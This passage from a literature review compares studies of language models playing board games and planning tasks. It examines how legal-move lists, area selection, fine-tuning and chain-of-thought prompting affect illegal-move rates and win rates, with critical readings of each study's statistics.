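Without area selection, the error rate rose more than fivefold to 0.313, not far below the CoT prompt's 0.362. The validation agent was still checking every move, so it must have approved many illegal ones. This suggests that reducing the number of moves to choose from prevented more illegal moves than checking the choice afterwards. Yang and colleagues similarly explain that with far fewer actions to consider, the action agent can easily find a legal one.

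The test does not completely separate the two effects. Without the area agent, the validation agent could no longer reject an area, which had been one way to recover from a bad choice. A smaller area may also have made the validation agent's job easier. Yang and colleagues treated validation as mandatory, so they did not test area selection without it. That test would have shown how much validation contributed.

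Removing the summary agent slightly lowered the error rate and cut token use by about a third. The win rate fell by 4.4 percentage points against the random player and 2.5 against the CoT prompt, but both drops are well within the noise. Yang and colleagues defend the summary by citing a drop of about five points without it, but these results show no clear benefit from keeping it.

Win rate also had little to do with legality in this experiment. The version without area selection broke the rules far more often than the full system, but its win rate was only 0.4 points higher against the CoT prompt and 2.9 points lower against the random player. Replacing about a quarter of the system's moves with random ones therefore had no measurable effect on its results. Either the replaced moves were not much better than random, or 200 games were too few to show the difference.

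### Other evidence on narrowing the choice

Other games offer some support for the idea that models break the rules more often when they have more moves to choose from. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) found that rates of illegal moves were generally higher in chess than in tic-tac-toe or Connect Four. It attributes this to chess having more possible moves and more complex rules. Because chess differs in both respects, the comparison cannot show how much of the increase comes from the number of moves.

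*LLM-Gomoku* (2025) describes a system that narrows the choice in a different way. In Gomoku, players try to get five stones in a row. The models often tried to place a stone on an occupied point. Asking the model to think again, or listing the illegal points in the prompt, helped early in the game. As the board filled up, neither was enough, and the program sometimes got stuck in an endless loop of retries.

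To solve this, the system took the point the model had proposed and its neighbours, and discarded any that were illegal. The model scored the remaining points, and the system played the one with the best score. If none of the original points was legal, the search widened to the next ring of neighbours. Like area selection in Goedendag, this gives the model a small part of the board to choose from. But the system also removes illegal points, so its success is not evidence that narrowing the choice is enough on its own.

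### Fine-tuning

Yang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o-mini further on its own games. They had the four-agent system play itself 100 times on the 4x4 board and collected 1,060 prompts and answers from the winning side for each of two tasks, choosing an area and choosing an action. They used these to train one model for each task and a third on both.

With the trained models, the system's win rates on the 10x10 board improved by about 10 percentage points on average, which is about one standard error of the win rates in the main experiment. Separate models for the two tasks did better than the single combined one. The training examples came only from the smaller board, so if the improvement is real, what the models learned carried over to a larger one.

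The training selected answers from players that had won, but some of those answers could have been illegal moves. Under random replacement, the harness swapped an illegal move for a legal one, and the player could still go on to win. Yang and colleagues report how fine-tuning affected win rates but not error rates, so it is unclear whether it made the system better at following the rules. They fine-tuned only their own system, so this does not change the comparison between the direct query and the CoT prompt.

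### Later work

There is no known replication of the Goedendag experiment. Yang's website did not list the paper in June 2026, but it lists only selected publications, so this is weak evidence that no conference version exists.

The closest later test also uses a new game on hexagonal tiles. For *Legal Is Not Good*, Lucca (2026) wrote a small strategy game, hexfolk, in November 2026, so that no model could have seen its rules. Two players build up cities and armies on an island, and a player wins by capturing the enemy capital or by having the higher score after 30 rounds. Unlike in Goedendag, both players can see everything. Lucca wrote down the questions and expected answers before running the test games, and had each pair of players play the same maps from both sides.

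The study compares two kinds of direct query and has no CoT condition. In the first kind, the model reads the rules and the state and writes an action. In the second, it also receives a numbered list of legal actions and can answer only with a number from the list. Lucca tested only two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B.

Without the list, 98% of the models' actions were illegal or unreadable in games against the random player and a simple rule-based one. In an early trial, most of the illegal actions were attempts to train a unit in a city whose tile was occupied, which the rules forbid. The prompt had not mentioned this rule, and Lucca added it before the main test. Such attempts still made up 75% of one model's invalid actions and 43% of the other's, so the omission had not been the only cause.

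With the list, the models made no illegal moves, but they lost most of their games against a random player, which Lucca had expected them to beat. Llama won 5 games, lost 37 and drew 8, while Ministral won 1, lost 47 and drew 2. One reason was that they ended their turns too early. A player in hexfolk can take several actions per turn, and the random player took an average of 2.8, while Llama took 0.9 and Ministral 0.4. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen 2.5 7B took almost as many actions as the random player and still did not beat it.

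Lucca handled illegal moves differently from Yang and colleagues. In hexfolk, an illegal move ends the player's turn, and the models with the list beat the same models without it, by 41 wins to 5 for Llama and 38 to 10 for Ministral. Replacing illegal moves with random legal ones would probably have reversed this result. A model that gives an invalid action 98% of the time would then have played random legal moves on almost every turn, and the random player beat both models that had the list.

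## Prompt comparisons in familiar games

Goedendag was unpublished, but most researchers comparing ways to ask for a move have used games with published rules, such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and poker. They usually put the legal moves in the prompt, so their results mainly show how well the models played. Generic CoT prompts helped some models and hurt others. Prompts that set out how to analyse the game helped much more reliably, although some also taught strategy. The models date from 2022 to 2024 and were not trained to reason, so their scores are out of date.

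### Ten games and four prompts

In *GTBENCH*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared four prompts in ten games. Four involve neither chance nor hidden information: tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Nim and Breakthrough, a race to get a piece across the board. The others are Kuhn Poker (played with three cards), Liar's Dice, the dice game Pig, a blind auction, a negotiation and a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

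The direct query ended with "Please return your answer without explanation!", an instruction that was not in the Goedendag prompt. With the CoT prompt, the model had to think about its situation and write down its thought before its action. With self-consistent CoT, the model wrote five reasoning traces and played the move that most of them led to. With tree of thoughts, it wrote several thoughts and voted for the best, then did the same for moves. All four prompts included the legal moves.

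To score a player, Duan and colleagues used its relative advantage:

relative advantage = (own points − opponent's points) / (own points + opponent's points)

A win is worth 1 point and a draw half a point. In games with payoffs, such as the auction, the points are the payoffs. When every match ends in a win, draw or loss, the formula reduces to (wins − losses) / matches. A score of 0 means the players are even, and 0.13 means a player took 56.5% of the points.

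Each pair of players played 50 matches of each game, and each player went first in half of them. The scores below are averages over the ten games, and the opponent always used the direct query.

| Model | Opponent | Direct query | CoT prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3-70b | GPT-3.5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | +0.03 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | +0.02 |
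| CodeLlama-34b | GPT-3.5 | −0.01 | −0.09 | −0.08 |
| CodeLlama-34b | GPT-4 | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Llama-2-70b | GPT-4 | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.13 |

Most of these changes are too small to distinguish from chance. If each of the 500 matches behind a score were an independent win or loss between equal players, the standard error would be 1/√500 ≈ 0.045 for a score and about 0.063 for a change. Only Llama-2's drop of 0.13 reaches two standard errors. The uncertainty may be larger, because the models ran with little randomness and may have repeated some matches almost move for move.

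The choice of opponent and the randomness of a model's answers mattered as much as the prompt. Llama-2 scored −0.20 against GPT-3.5, apparently also with the direct query, but −0.10 against GPT-4, even though GPT-4 was the stronger player overall. In a smaller test, GPT-3.5 played against itself with one side's answers made more random. That side scored −0.34 in the games without chance, a bigger effect than any in the table.

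Only the GPT-3.5 row compares the two prompts in games against each other, and the CoT prompt came out 0.02 ahead. Duan and colleagues cite this as a case of a powerful model benefiting from reasoning. But the five other CoT wordings they tried with GPT-3.5 all did worse than the direct query. One of these, "First, think about your current situation," is almost the same as the opening of the prompt that came out ahead. The gain is therefore probably noise, and the six wordings together suggest that CoT prompts did not help GPT-3.5 and may have hurt it slightly.

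Matches against Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a search program that simulated 1,000 continuations per move, were less informative. Whatever the prompt, every model lost practically every match to it in the four games without chance and nearly every match in Liar's Dice, so these results can't show whether one prompt was better than another. The other games were closer because they involved luck and hidden cards, and GPT-4 beat MCTS in Kuhn Poker.

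### Illegal moves despite a list

Duan and colleagues discarded any match in which a player made an illegal move and played another, so the scores above cover only matches without illegal moves. The completion rate is the share of matches that were valid, calculated as 50 divided by the number of matches needed to get 50 valid ones.

| Model | All games, direct | All games, CoT | Breakthrough, direct | Breakthrough, CoT |
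|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Mistral-7b-Orca | 99% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| CodeLlama-34b | 99% | 92% | 89% | 58% |
| Llama-2-70b | 100% | 90% | 100% | 64% |

With the CoT prompt, CodeLlama and Llama-2 broke the rules more often, even though they were given a list of legal moves. This matches the result for GPT-4o-mini in Goedendag, where the model had no such list. The rates are per match, so the change per move is smaller than the change in these rates. If a player has ten turns in a match and its errors are independent, a completion rate of 64% corresponds to an illegal move on about 4% of turns.

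In one failed game of Nim, where players remove matches from piles, GPT-3.5 wrote that three matches remained and that it should leave two. It then tried to take six. Taking a vote among five reasoning traces helped in some games but not in others. It raised CodeLlama's completion rate from 58% to 71% in Breakthrough but lowered it from 82% to 71% in tic-tac-toe.

Discarding these matches makes the CoT prompt look better than it should. If illegal moves had counted as losses, Llama-2 would have lost roughly a third of its Breakthrough matches from those moves alone, and its score would have dropped more than the table shows.

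### Prompts that teach the game

The ten-game test used a generic CoT prompt. In *GAMEBoT*, Lin, Roberts and colleagues (2024) wrote and tested game-specific CoT prompts for tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. These prompts have the model locate both players' pieces, then check each legal move line by line for a win for itself or its opponent. The model should take a winning move if it has one and otherwise block its opponent's.

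Five models each played 20 matches against themselves. One side used the game-specific prompt, and the other used either an "action-only" prompt, which is a direct query, or a generic CoT prompt. Results are wins, draws and losses for the game-specific prompt.

| Model | Tic-tac-toe, vs direct | Tic-tac-toe, vs generic | Connect Four, vs direct | Connect Four, vs generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18-0-2 | 14-1-5 | 15-0-5 | 12-0-8 |
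| GPT-4o mini | 13-3-4 | 12-5-3 | 11-0-9 | 12-0-8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9-7-4 | 7-9-4 | 12-0-8 | 10-0-10 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 13-4-3 | 7-7-6 | 11-0-9 | 11-0-9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16-0-4 | 14-0-6 | 14-0-6 | 13-0-7 |
| Total | 69-14-17 | 54-22-24 | 63-0-37 | 58-0-42 |

The game-specific prompt won every series except one, which it tied. Single rows are weak evidence, since chance alone would often produce 11-9 or 12-8, but the totals are stronger. If the matches were independent, either tic-tac-toe total would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The 63-37 total against the direct query in Connect Four would also be unlikely, though less so, while the 58-42 total against the generic prompt could plausibly be due to chance.

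No games matched the direct query against the generic CoT prompt. An indirect comparison slightly favours the generic prompt, which lost to the game-specific prompt by a smaller margin than the direct query did in both games. Averaged over the two games, the difference is a little under two standard errors. Even a clear difference would not show that the generic prompt beats the direct query, because a prompt can do better against a common opponent and still lose head to head.

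The larger problem is that the game-specific prompts contain advice as well as questions. The tic-tac-toe prompt explains which squares to open with, how to answer each reply and how to create two threats at once. The Connect Four prompt recommends the central columns and warns against making a winning square available to the opponent. Lin and colleagues took this advice from guides by human players. They did not test a direct query with the same advice, so the results do not show how much of the gain came from the advice and how much from writing out the analysis.

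One tic-tac-toe position suggests that the written check was useful in itself. With the generic prompt, Llama 3.1 70B chose a corner and claimed that this left X no immediate way to win, although X could win by playing a second corner. With the game-specific prompt, it found that the second corner was a winning move for both sides. A player can find that move by checking every line, without any strategic advice.

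Legal moves probably played a smaller part. The tic-tac-toe prompt's worked example lists the legal moves, while the Connect Four prompt does not mention such a list. But Connect Four has at most seven legal moves, one for each column that is not full. The scores do not separate matches lost through illegal moves from those lost through bad ones.

Lin and colleagues removed the strict sequence of steps for later models trained to reason, because they had found that too much structure could limit these models' performance.

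### Games with a single choice

In a matrix game, each player picks an action, and a table shows what both receive for each combination of actions. Gandhi, Sadigh and Goodman (2023) used such games in *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models* to test how well a model could respond to a simple opponent that picks the action with the highest average payoff for itself.

Suppose the model can play A or B, and its opponent, Bob, can play C or D. C gives Bob 4 if the model plays A and 1 if it plays B, an average of 2.5. D always gives him 3, so he plays D. The model gets 5 for A against C and 0 for A against D, while B gives it 2 against C and 1 against D. B is the right answer because Bob will play D, even though A has the higher average. To find it, the model has to work out Bob's choice before its own.

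The main tests used code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022. With the CoT prompts, the model could write freely before naming its action, but the program let it name only valid actions. Accuracy therefore measures only the quality of the choice. The table gives the number of correct choices.

| Prompt | Simultaneous choices (of 35) | One player after the other (of 35) | Two stages (of 30) | Total (of 100) |
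|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct query | 10 | 21 | 9 | 40 |
| Generic CoT | 17 | 19 | 11 | 47 |
| Two examples, answers only | 13 | 25 | 8 | 46 |
| Two examples with structured reasoning | 35 | 35 | 27 | 97 |

Guessing between two actions would get about half the simultaneous games right. The direct query did worse, and "Let's think step by step" only brought the model up to the level of guessing. The gain of 7 over all 100 games could be due to chance.

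The structured examples worked through each of the opponent's options, compared the payoffs, and then did the same for the model's own options. Gandhi and colleagues also tested versions without the search through the options or without the explanations of how to value them, and the results suggest that both parts contributed. The model got 23 of the 35 simultaneous games right without the search and 31 without the explanations. In the sequential games, it did worse without the explanations (24 right) than without the search (26 right).

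The model also handled goals that the examples had not covered, such as helping the opponent or maximizing the players' combined payoff. With the structured prompt, it chose correctly in 138 of 140 such games, compared with 49 with the direct query and 78 with generic CoT. The generic prompt did make a clear difference here, but more than half of the gain came from games in which the model had to help its opponent, where its score rose from 1 of 35 to 18 of 35.

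This is the clearest evidence that written reasoning can improve the choice of a move. The model scored 97 with the structured prompt and 46 with the answers-only prompt, though both prompts included two solved games. But the structured examples also showed the model a short, complete method for solving games of this type, and no such method exists for chess or Goedendag.

### Lesser-known games and long games

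Costarelli, Allen and colleagues (2024) chose nine published games for *GAMEBENCH*, including Hive, Santorini and Codenames. They knew of no strategy guides or dedicated strategy forums for these games. GPT-4 had already learned the rules, so the games are more familiar than Goedendag but less familiar than tic-tac-toe. Each prompt showed the available actions, and the CoT prompt then asked the model to reason aloud about which action would give it the best chance of winning.

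The ratings come from the Bradley–Terry model, in which a player with rating a beats one with rating b with probability

P = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Generic CoT raised GPT-3.5's overall rating from −0.48 to 0.06 and GPT-4's from −0.89 to 0.16. By the rating formula, GPT-4 with CoT should beat GPT-4 without it about 74% of the time, compared with 63% for GPT-3.5. The random player was rated −0.50 and a human player 1.76. A more elaborate method, in which GPT-4 searched through its own predictions of future states, was rated −0.10. Costarelli and colleagues suggest that errors in the predicted states may have built up.

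GPT-4's gain is less impressive than it looks, because its rating without CoT depends heavily on a few very bad results. Costarelli and colleagues attribute the low rating to Sea Battle, where they write that GPT-4 lost every match. However, their tables show that it took 20% of the points in that game, and suggest that the cause was Air, Land, and Sea, where it scored no points and had a rating of −7.38. They acknowledge that their overall rating gives too much weight to one bad game.

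GPT-4's rating was higher with CoT in eight of the nine games, all but Santorini. GPT-3.5's rating was higher with CoT in five games, lower in three and the same in one. The number of matches was small and varied between games, but the GPT-4 results are still the strongest evidence for a generic CoT prompt in these comparisons.

Atari games require far more decisions. *TextAtari* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) turned 23 of them into text and had three small open-weight models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama 3.1 8B) play for up to 1,000 steps per run. All the prompts listed the legal actions. The direct prompt asked only for an action, while the CoT prompt also asked for the model's thoughts. In a third version, the model also reviewed its own play after each episode and received up to three of these reviews in later episodes.

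Neither kind of reasoning helped consistently, and the effect varied widely between models and games. In over 90% of scenarios, the models scored less than a tenth of the human score. Adding a summary of the game's manual or a record of expert play helped more, improving performance by over 100% on average. However, the comparison of prompts doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the CoT prompt also contained worked examples and sometimes a memory of earlier steps.

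### Why the results differ

Duan and colleagues explain their results by arguing that powerful models use reasoning well, while reasoning introduces mistakes in ordinary ones. CodeLlama and Llama-2 fit this explanation, since both played worse and made more illegal moves with CoT. GPT-4's larger gain in the nine lesser-known games also fits. But the stronger models' gains in the ten-game test were within the noise, and in matches against a random player, CoT substantially improved only Mistral-7b-Orca, one of the smallest models.

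The content of the prompt explains more than the model's strength does. In the matrix games, the same model went from 47 correct answers to 97 when worked examples replaced "Let's think step by step", so its strength cannot account for the difference. A generic prompt doesn't specify what to check, and a weak model may check the wrong things or nothing at all. The Atari results suggest that information about the game can matter more than an instruction to reason. Separating the two in tic-tac-toe would require testing prompts with and without advice, each with and without reasoning. Lin and colleagues tested all of these except advice without reasoning.

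Length limits probably account for some failures. In the ten-game test, the models could write at most 1,024 tokens per reply and the CoT prompt put the move after the thought, so a model that wrote too much would have run out of space before naming a move. In Lin and colleagues' test, the limit of 4,096 tokens left room for only two or three sub-questions per game. The most direct evidence comes from Gandhi and colleagues, who found that in matrix games with up to six actions or five players, the reasoning exceeded the amount of text the model could handle and accuracy fell. When they split the work into separate calls, the model solved these games perfectly.

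Reasoning can also go wrong across several turns, even if each move looks sensible on its own. In 2024, Hu, Huang and Liu described an example in PokéLLMon, a system in which a language model fights Pokémon battles. Against a strong opponent, the model often switched Pokémon several turns in a row, giving up the chance to attack each time. The researchers called this "panic switching" and found that CoT prompts made it worse. Generating several answers and playing the most common one reduced it.

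Something similar could have happened in the ten-game test, where the prompts listed a player's earlier moves but not the reasoning behind them. A model that wrote a new plan each turn could abandon the previous one halfway through. In a matrix game with a single choice, there is no earlier plan to abandon, which may be one reason structured reasoning worked so well there.

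## Tests of whether models can find the legal actions

Most of the prompts in the previous section listed the legal moves. Without such a list, a model has to work them out from the rules. In tests on planning problems and chess positions, the same models were much more accurate when they reasoned more. Tests on Ludo and on a collection of 35 games only compare different models, but they show which kinds of rules cause mistakes.

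### Planning problems with and without reasoning

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used ACPBench-Hard, a set of 1,040 questions about planning problems. A planning problem is like a game for one player. It has a starting state, a goal and a set of actions, each with conditions that must hold before the player can take it. In a delivery problem, for example, an aeroplane can fly between two places only if both are airports and it is at the first one. An action is called applicable when its conditions hold, so an applicable action is like a legal move.

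The benchmark has eight tasks with 130 questions each, drawn from 13 kinds of planning problem. A program marks every answer right or wrong. The table lists six of the tasks with the accuracy of Gemma 4 12B, an open-weight Google model, on each when it reasoned before answering.

| Task | What the model has to give | Accuracy with CoT |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Every action that is possible now | 35.4% |
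| Progression | The facts that change after a given action | 77.7% |
| Validation | The first step in a plan that is impossible | 93.1% |
| Reachability | A fact that can never become true, or "none" | 46.9% |
| Action reachability | An action that can never become possible, or "none" | 7.7% |
| Landmarks | A fact that must become true in every successful plan | 57.7% |

The other two tasks are to remove unnecessary steps from a plan and to name an action that leads towards the goal.

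The applicability task is the closest match to finding the legal moves in a game. The model has to list every applicable action, and its answer counts as correct only if the list matches exactly. Even with reasoning, Gemma got only 35.4% right, and a larger model, Qwen3.5 27B, got 39.2%. But Gemma found the first impossible step in a plan 93.1% of the time. It could usually tell whether a given action was possible, and had much more trouble listing all the possible actions.

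A model could score this low on applicability even if it checked single actions fairly reliably. If it had 30 actions to check and its errors were independent, an accuracy of 96.6% per action would produce the same rate.

The main experiment used nine smaller open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and Granite 3.3 families, with up to 27 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues left out the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results may not apply to them. Each model answered the questions in three conditions:

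- **Direct:** The prompt could include up to two examples, which showed only the answers. The model's thinking mode was off.
- **CoT:** The examples showed the reasoning as well, and thinking mode was on.
- **Scratchpad:** Thinking mode was on, and the model could also read and write files. The prompt told it to record the states it had visited, the dead ends it had found and the options it had yet to try.

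On a subset of the questions, Qwen3.5 27B got 46.8% right in the direct condition, 63.0% with CoT and 48.8% with the scratchpad, so the scratchpad files cancelled out most of the benefit of reasoning. Gemma models rarely used the files, while Qwen models used them more often but explored few states.

The difference of 16 percentage points between direct answers and CoT is large, but thinking mode alone, without the reasoning in the examples, could account for much of it. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of a CoT prompt and trained reasoning.

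The conditions also differed in repetition penalty, a setting that makes a model less likely to use words that have already appeared. Huang and colleagues set it to 1.4 for direct answers, to stop small models from repeating themselves endlessly, and to 1.05 for CoT. A list of applicable actions has to repeat the same names many times, so the higher penalty may have made models leave out or misname actions. Part of CoT's advantage on applicability could therefore come from this setting.

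### Two planning abilities

Huang and colleagues do not report the direct condition's accuracy on each task. They used a statistical model from educational testing to estimate how reasoning affected different kinds of task. In the simplest form of that model, each test-taker has one ability θ and each question has one difficulty b. The probability of a correct answer is σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). A test-taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

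Their preferred version has two abilities and multiplies the two probabilities:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Applicability, progression and validation depend mostly on an ability the researchers call operational reasoning. Reachability, action reachability and landmarks depend mostly on another, structural enumeration. A model that is weak in one ability cannot make up for it with the other. In chess, operational reasoning would cover which moves are legal now and what the board looks like after each one. Structural enumeration would cover questions such as whether a trapped bishop can ever get out.

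In the first version of the analysis, chain-of-thought prompting raised operational ability by 4.02 and lowered structural ability by 0.49. In a revised version, the effects were smaller, at +1.81 and −0.39. Larger models had more operational ability but no more structural ability.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting the operational part of a question right. An increase of 1.81 in operational ability would raise that chance to 86%. If the structural part is easy and the model has an 88% chance of getting it right, its accuracy on the whole question would rise from 44% to 76%. If its chance on the structural part is only 10%, accuracy would rise from 5% to 9%.

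The evidence that reasoning helps with operational tasks is stronger than the evidence that it does not help with structural ones. Almost every model failed almost every question on action reachability, so this task says little about whether reasoning made a difference. It is also uncertain whether there are two separate abilities at all. Huang and colleagues chose two over one partly with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters:

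BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the sample size and L is the likelihood of the data. The BIC values in the paper correspond to n = 9, the number of language models. The same formula favours a single ability for any n of 10 or more, such as 27, the number of combinations of model and condition in the experiment. A test on held-out answers slightly favours two abilities. The version with two abilities predicted 86.1% of these answers correctly, compared with 84.7% for the version with one.

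The researchers also wrote a CoT prompt specifically for structural tasks, which told the model to identify landmarks and consider what was reachable before answering. It raised accuracy on those tasks by 5.1 and 3.3 percentage points in the two Granite models but did not help Gemma. On operational tasks, accuracy was lower than with the generic CoT prompt, by 16.4 points in the larger Granite model and 21.3 in the smallest Gemma. A specific prompt can therefore make a model worse at finding legal actions if it draws attention to something else.

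Models did much better on structural tasks when the question supplied a candidate answer. In one comparison using CoT prompts, accuracy on action reachability was 80.8% when the model was asked whether a particular action could ever become possible, and 6.9% when it had to find an impossible action itself. Guessing would give about 50% on the yes-or-no questions, so the gap between these figures overstates the difference in skill.

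### Listing every legal move in 35 games

Świechowski and colleagues gave four models the rules of 35 games in a formal language, together with a position, and asked for every legal move. The games included chess, checkers, Othello, Connect Four and a Rubik's cube puzzle. They instructed the models to list the moves without explanation.

The researchers scored the lists with the exact-set rate and the Jaccard index, but gave an answer 0 on both measures if it contained an illegal action. Suppose that a position has 20 legal moves. A model that lists 18 of them and nothing else has a Jaccard index of 18/20 = 0.90. If it also lists two illegal moves, the usual index falls to 18/22 ≈ 0.82, but the researchers' rule sets it to 0.

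| Model | Average Jaccard index | Average exact-set rate | Exact-set rate in chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.963 | 0.839 | 0.150 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.886 | 0.691 | 0.000 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.865 | 0.711 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.486 | 0.141 | 0.000 |

If the strict rule applied to this task, as its wording suggests, a list with an illegal move scored 0 and no list could score more than 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average of 0.963 would then mean that at least 96.3% of its lists had no illegal moves. In chess, where it averaged 0.783, the share would be at least 78.3%. Most of its mistakes would therefore be lists that left out legal moves.

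Gemini 2.5 Pro listed the exact set of legal actions in every test position in 23 of the 35 games. It did so in fewer than half of the positions in six games: chess, three versions of Othello, and two less familiar games, platformJumpers and snakeAssemblit. Its rate in chess was 0.150, which would be 3 correct lists out of 20 if, as the scores suggest, each game had 20 test positions.

In chess and Othello, whether a move is legal can depend on much of the board. A chess move is illegal if it exposes the player's own king to attack, even from a distant piece, and an Othello player has to check up to eight directions for discs to trap.

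The models had trouble with different games. GPT-OSS listed the exact set of legal actions in 80% of positions in platformJumpers, compared with 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and also did better in all three versions of Othello. In checkers, GPT-OSS scored 5% and Gemini 80%. An average over many games hides these differences, and a test with only one game could have ranked either model higher, depending on the game.

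Llama 3.3 70B's average is also misleading because the model got every list right in four games and no list right in 29. One of the four is the Rubik's cube puzzle, in which the player can always turn any face, so a model can get full marks without considering the position.

Listing legal moves was harder than working out what a move does. When Świechowski and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the players' next moves and asked for the resulting state, it was exactly right 95.6% of the time, compared with 83.9% when it had to list the legal moves. Gemma 4 12B also did much better on progression than on applicability in ACPBench-Hard.

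The researchers also looked at the kinds of mistakes that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash made across their tests:

- **Ignoring a restriction:** In a game called battlebrushes, players can move in only four directions, but the models sometimes proposed diagonal moves. The rule for legal moves uses the word "adjacent", which a separate rule defines. The models may have used the ordinary meaning of the word instead.
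- **Adding a missing rule:** The rules of a trading game left out what happens to a player's old goods when the player buys a different kind. Gemini 2.5 Pro noticed this when the researchers asked whether the rules had any mistakes. When predicting the next state, however, the models acted as if the missing rules were there.
- **Keeping old facts:** In some versions of checkers, the models kept facts about the white squares that should have disappeared after the first move.
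- **Using the wrong format:** Some answers had the right content but put brackets in the wrong place, which made them invalid.

When models add rules or ignore definitions, it suggests they partly rely on what they expect a game to be like. To test this, Świechowski and colleagues replaced the meaningful names in the rules with other words or random strings. After five moves, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted the game state exactly 73.4% of the time with the original names, 64.3% with random strings and 52.3% with unrelated dictionary words, so misleading names did more harm than meaningless ones. They report these results only for predicting the state after several moves, so it is unknown whether the same is true of listing legal moves.

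These tests cannot show how much reasoning helped, because no model was tested both with and without it. The prompt asked for no explanation, but the two Gemini models and GPT-OSS are trained to reason before they answer, while Llama 3.3 is not. Llama's much lower scores are consistent with the idea that reasoning helps models find legal actions, but Llama also differs from the others in training data, size and developer.

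### Unfamiliar chess positions

In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, models had to give a single move in each position, not a list. The test used 500 positions of each of three kinds. The familiar ones were openings that each appeared at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The less familiar ones came from playing ten random moves for each side. The least familiar ones had each side's king and up to ten of its other pieces on random squares.

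GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, received the same prompt at two settings for how much it reasons, minimal and moderate.

| Positions | Legal moves, minimal reasoning | Legal moves, moderate reasoning | Average tokens, moderate reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar openings | 97.0% | 100% | 3,426 |
| After random moves | 79.0% | 100% | 11,800 |
| Randomly placed pieces | 35.0% | 87.6% | 16,953 |

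With more reasoning, the illegal-move rate in positions with randomly placed pieces fell from 65.0% to 12.4%. This is the clearest evidence in these tests that reasoning helps a model play legally, because only the reasoning setting changed. It applies to trained reasoning, not CoT prompts, because the prompt asked for an explanation only after the move.

In Goedendag, by contrast, GPT-4o-mini made more illegal moves with a CoT prompt. One likely reason is that it wrote much less than GPT-5. GPT-4o-mini used about 7,000 tokens for an entire game, while GPT-5 used about 17,000 for a single move in the least familiar positions. GPT-5 also learned in training to reason towards correct answers, whereas GPT-4o-mini only followed the instructions in its prompt. The games and the models differ in other ways, so the comparison does not show which difference caused the result.

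More reasoning also improved the quality of GPT-5's legal moves. With randomly placed pieces, they were worse than the best move by an average of 5.4 pawns at the minimal reasoning setting and 1.9 pawns at the moderate one.

With moderate reasoning, almost all of GPT-5's remaining illegal moves were failures to get out of check. This explains its results better than the paper's broader interpretation, that the remaining illegal moves reflect a failure to apply the rules in unfamiliar positions. The player to move was in check in 54% of the positions with randomly placed pieces, compared with 0.4% of the openings. A player in check must deal with the threat to the king, so many normally legal moves become illegal. At that reasoning level, GPT-5 made an illegal move in 21.9% of the positions in which it was in check and in only 0.9% of the others.

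In one such position, White could win by moving the king out of check. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 suggested an illegal knight capture that left the king in check. With moderate reasoning, it suggested a legal capture that lost the game.

Unfamiliarity still had some effect on weaker models. When it was not in check, GPT-4o, from 2024, made illegal moves in 32.7% of positions reached by random moves and 51.7% of positions with randomly placed pieces. The two sets of positions also differ in other ways, such as the number of pieces, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of familiarity.

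The researchers later tested Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6, released in December 2025 and February 2026, at their lowest reasoning settings. In familiar openings, these models made illegal moves 0.2% and 2.2% of the time. With randomly placed pieces, the rates were 51.6% and 72.0%. Newer models therefore also had trouble with such positions when they reasoned little, but these results do not show how much a higher setting would have helped.

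Claude's rate is partly due to the test's limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. In 200 of the 500 positions with randomly placed pieces, Claude reached the limit because it started to reason in its answer, although the prompt asked for only structured data. The researchers counted a cut-off answer with no legal move as illegal. Without the cut-off answers, the rate was 54.3%. Switching off a model's thinking mode and asking for a fixed format therefore does not guarantee a direct answer.

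### Legal moves in Ludo

In Ludo, a player rolls a die and chooses one of at most four pieces to move. *LUDOBENCH* tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on positions from 12 kinds of situation. These were direct queries, since each model had to give the number of a piece before any visible reasoning. The table gives illegal-move rates, with 40 positions for each situation. The average covers 11 situations and excludes a separate test of whether models hold grudges.

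| Model | Average | A piece can capture | The roll would overshoot the finish | A six earns an extra turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | under 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | under 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen-Plus | 4% | 0% | 43% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8% | 10% | 8% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10% | 15% | 5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39% | 50% | 55% | 0% |

DeepSeek-Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku made almost no illegal moves, as theory predicts when the rules are simple and the model is given the complete state. To avoid overshooting, for example, a model only has to compare the roll with the distance to the finish. Qwen-Plus often chose moves that overshot the finish but made almost no other illegal moves, so it probably had trouble with this rule rather than with reading the board.

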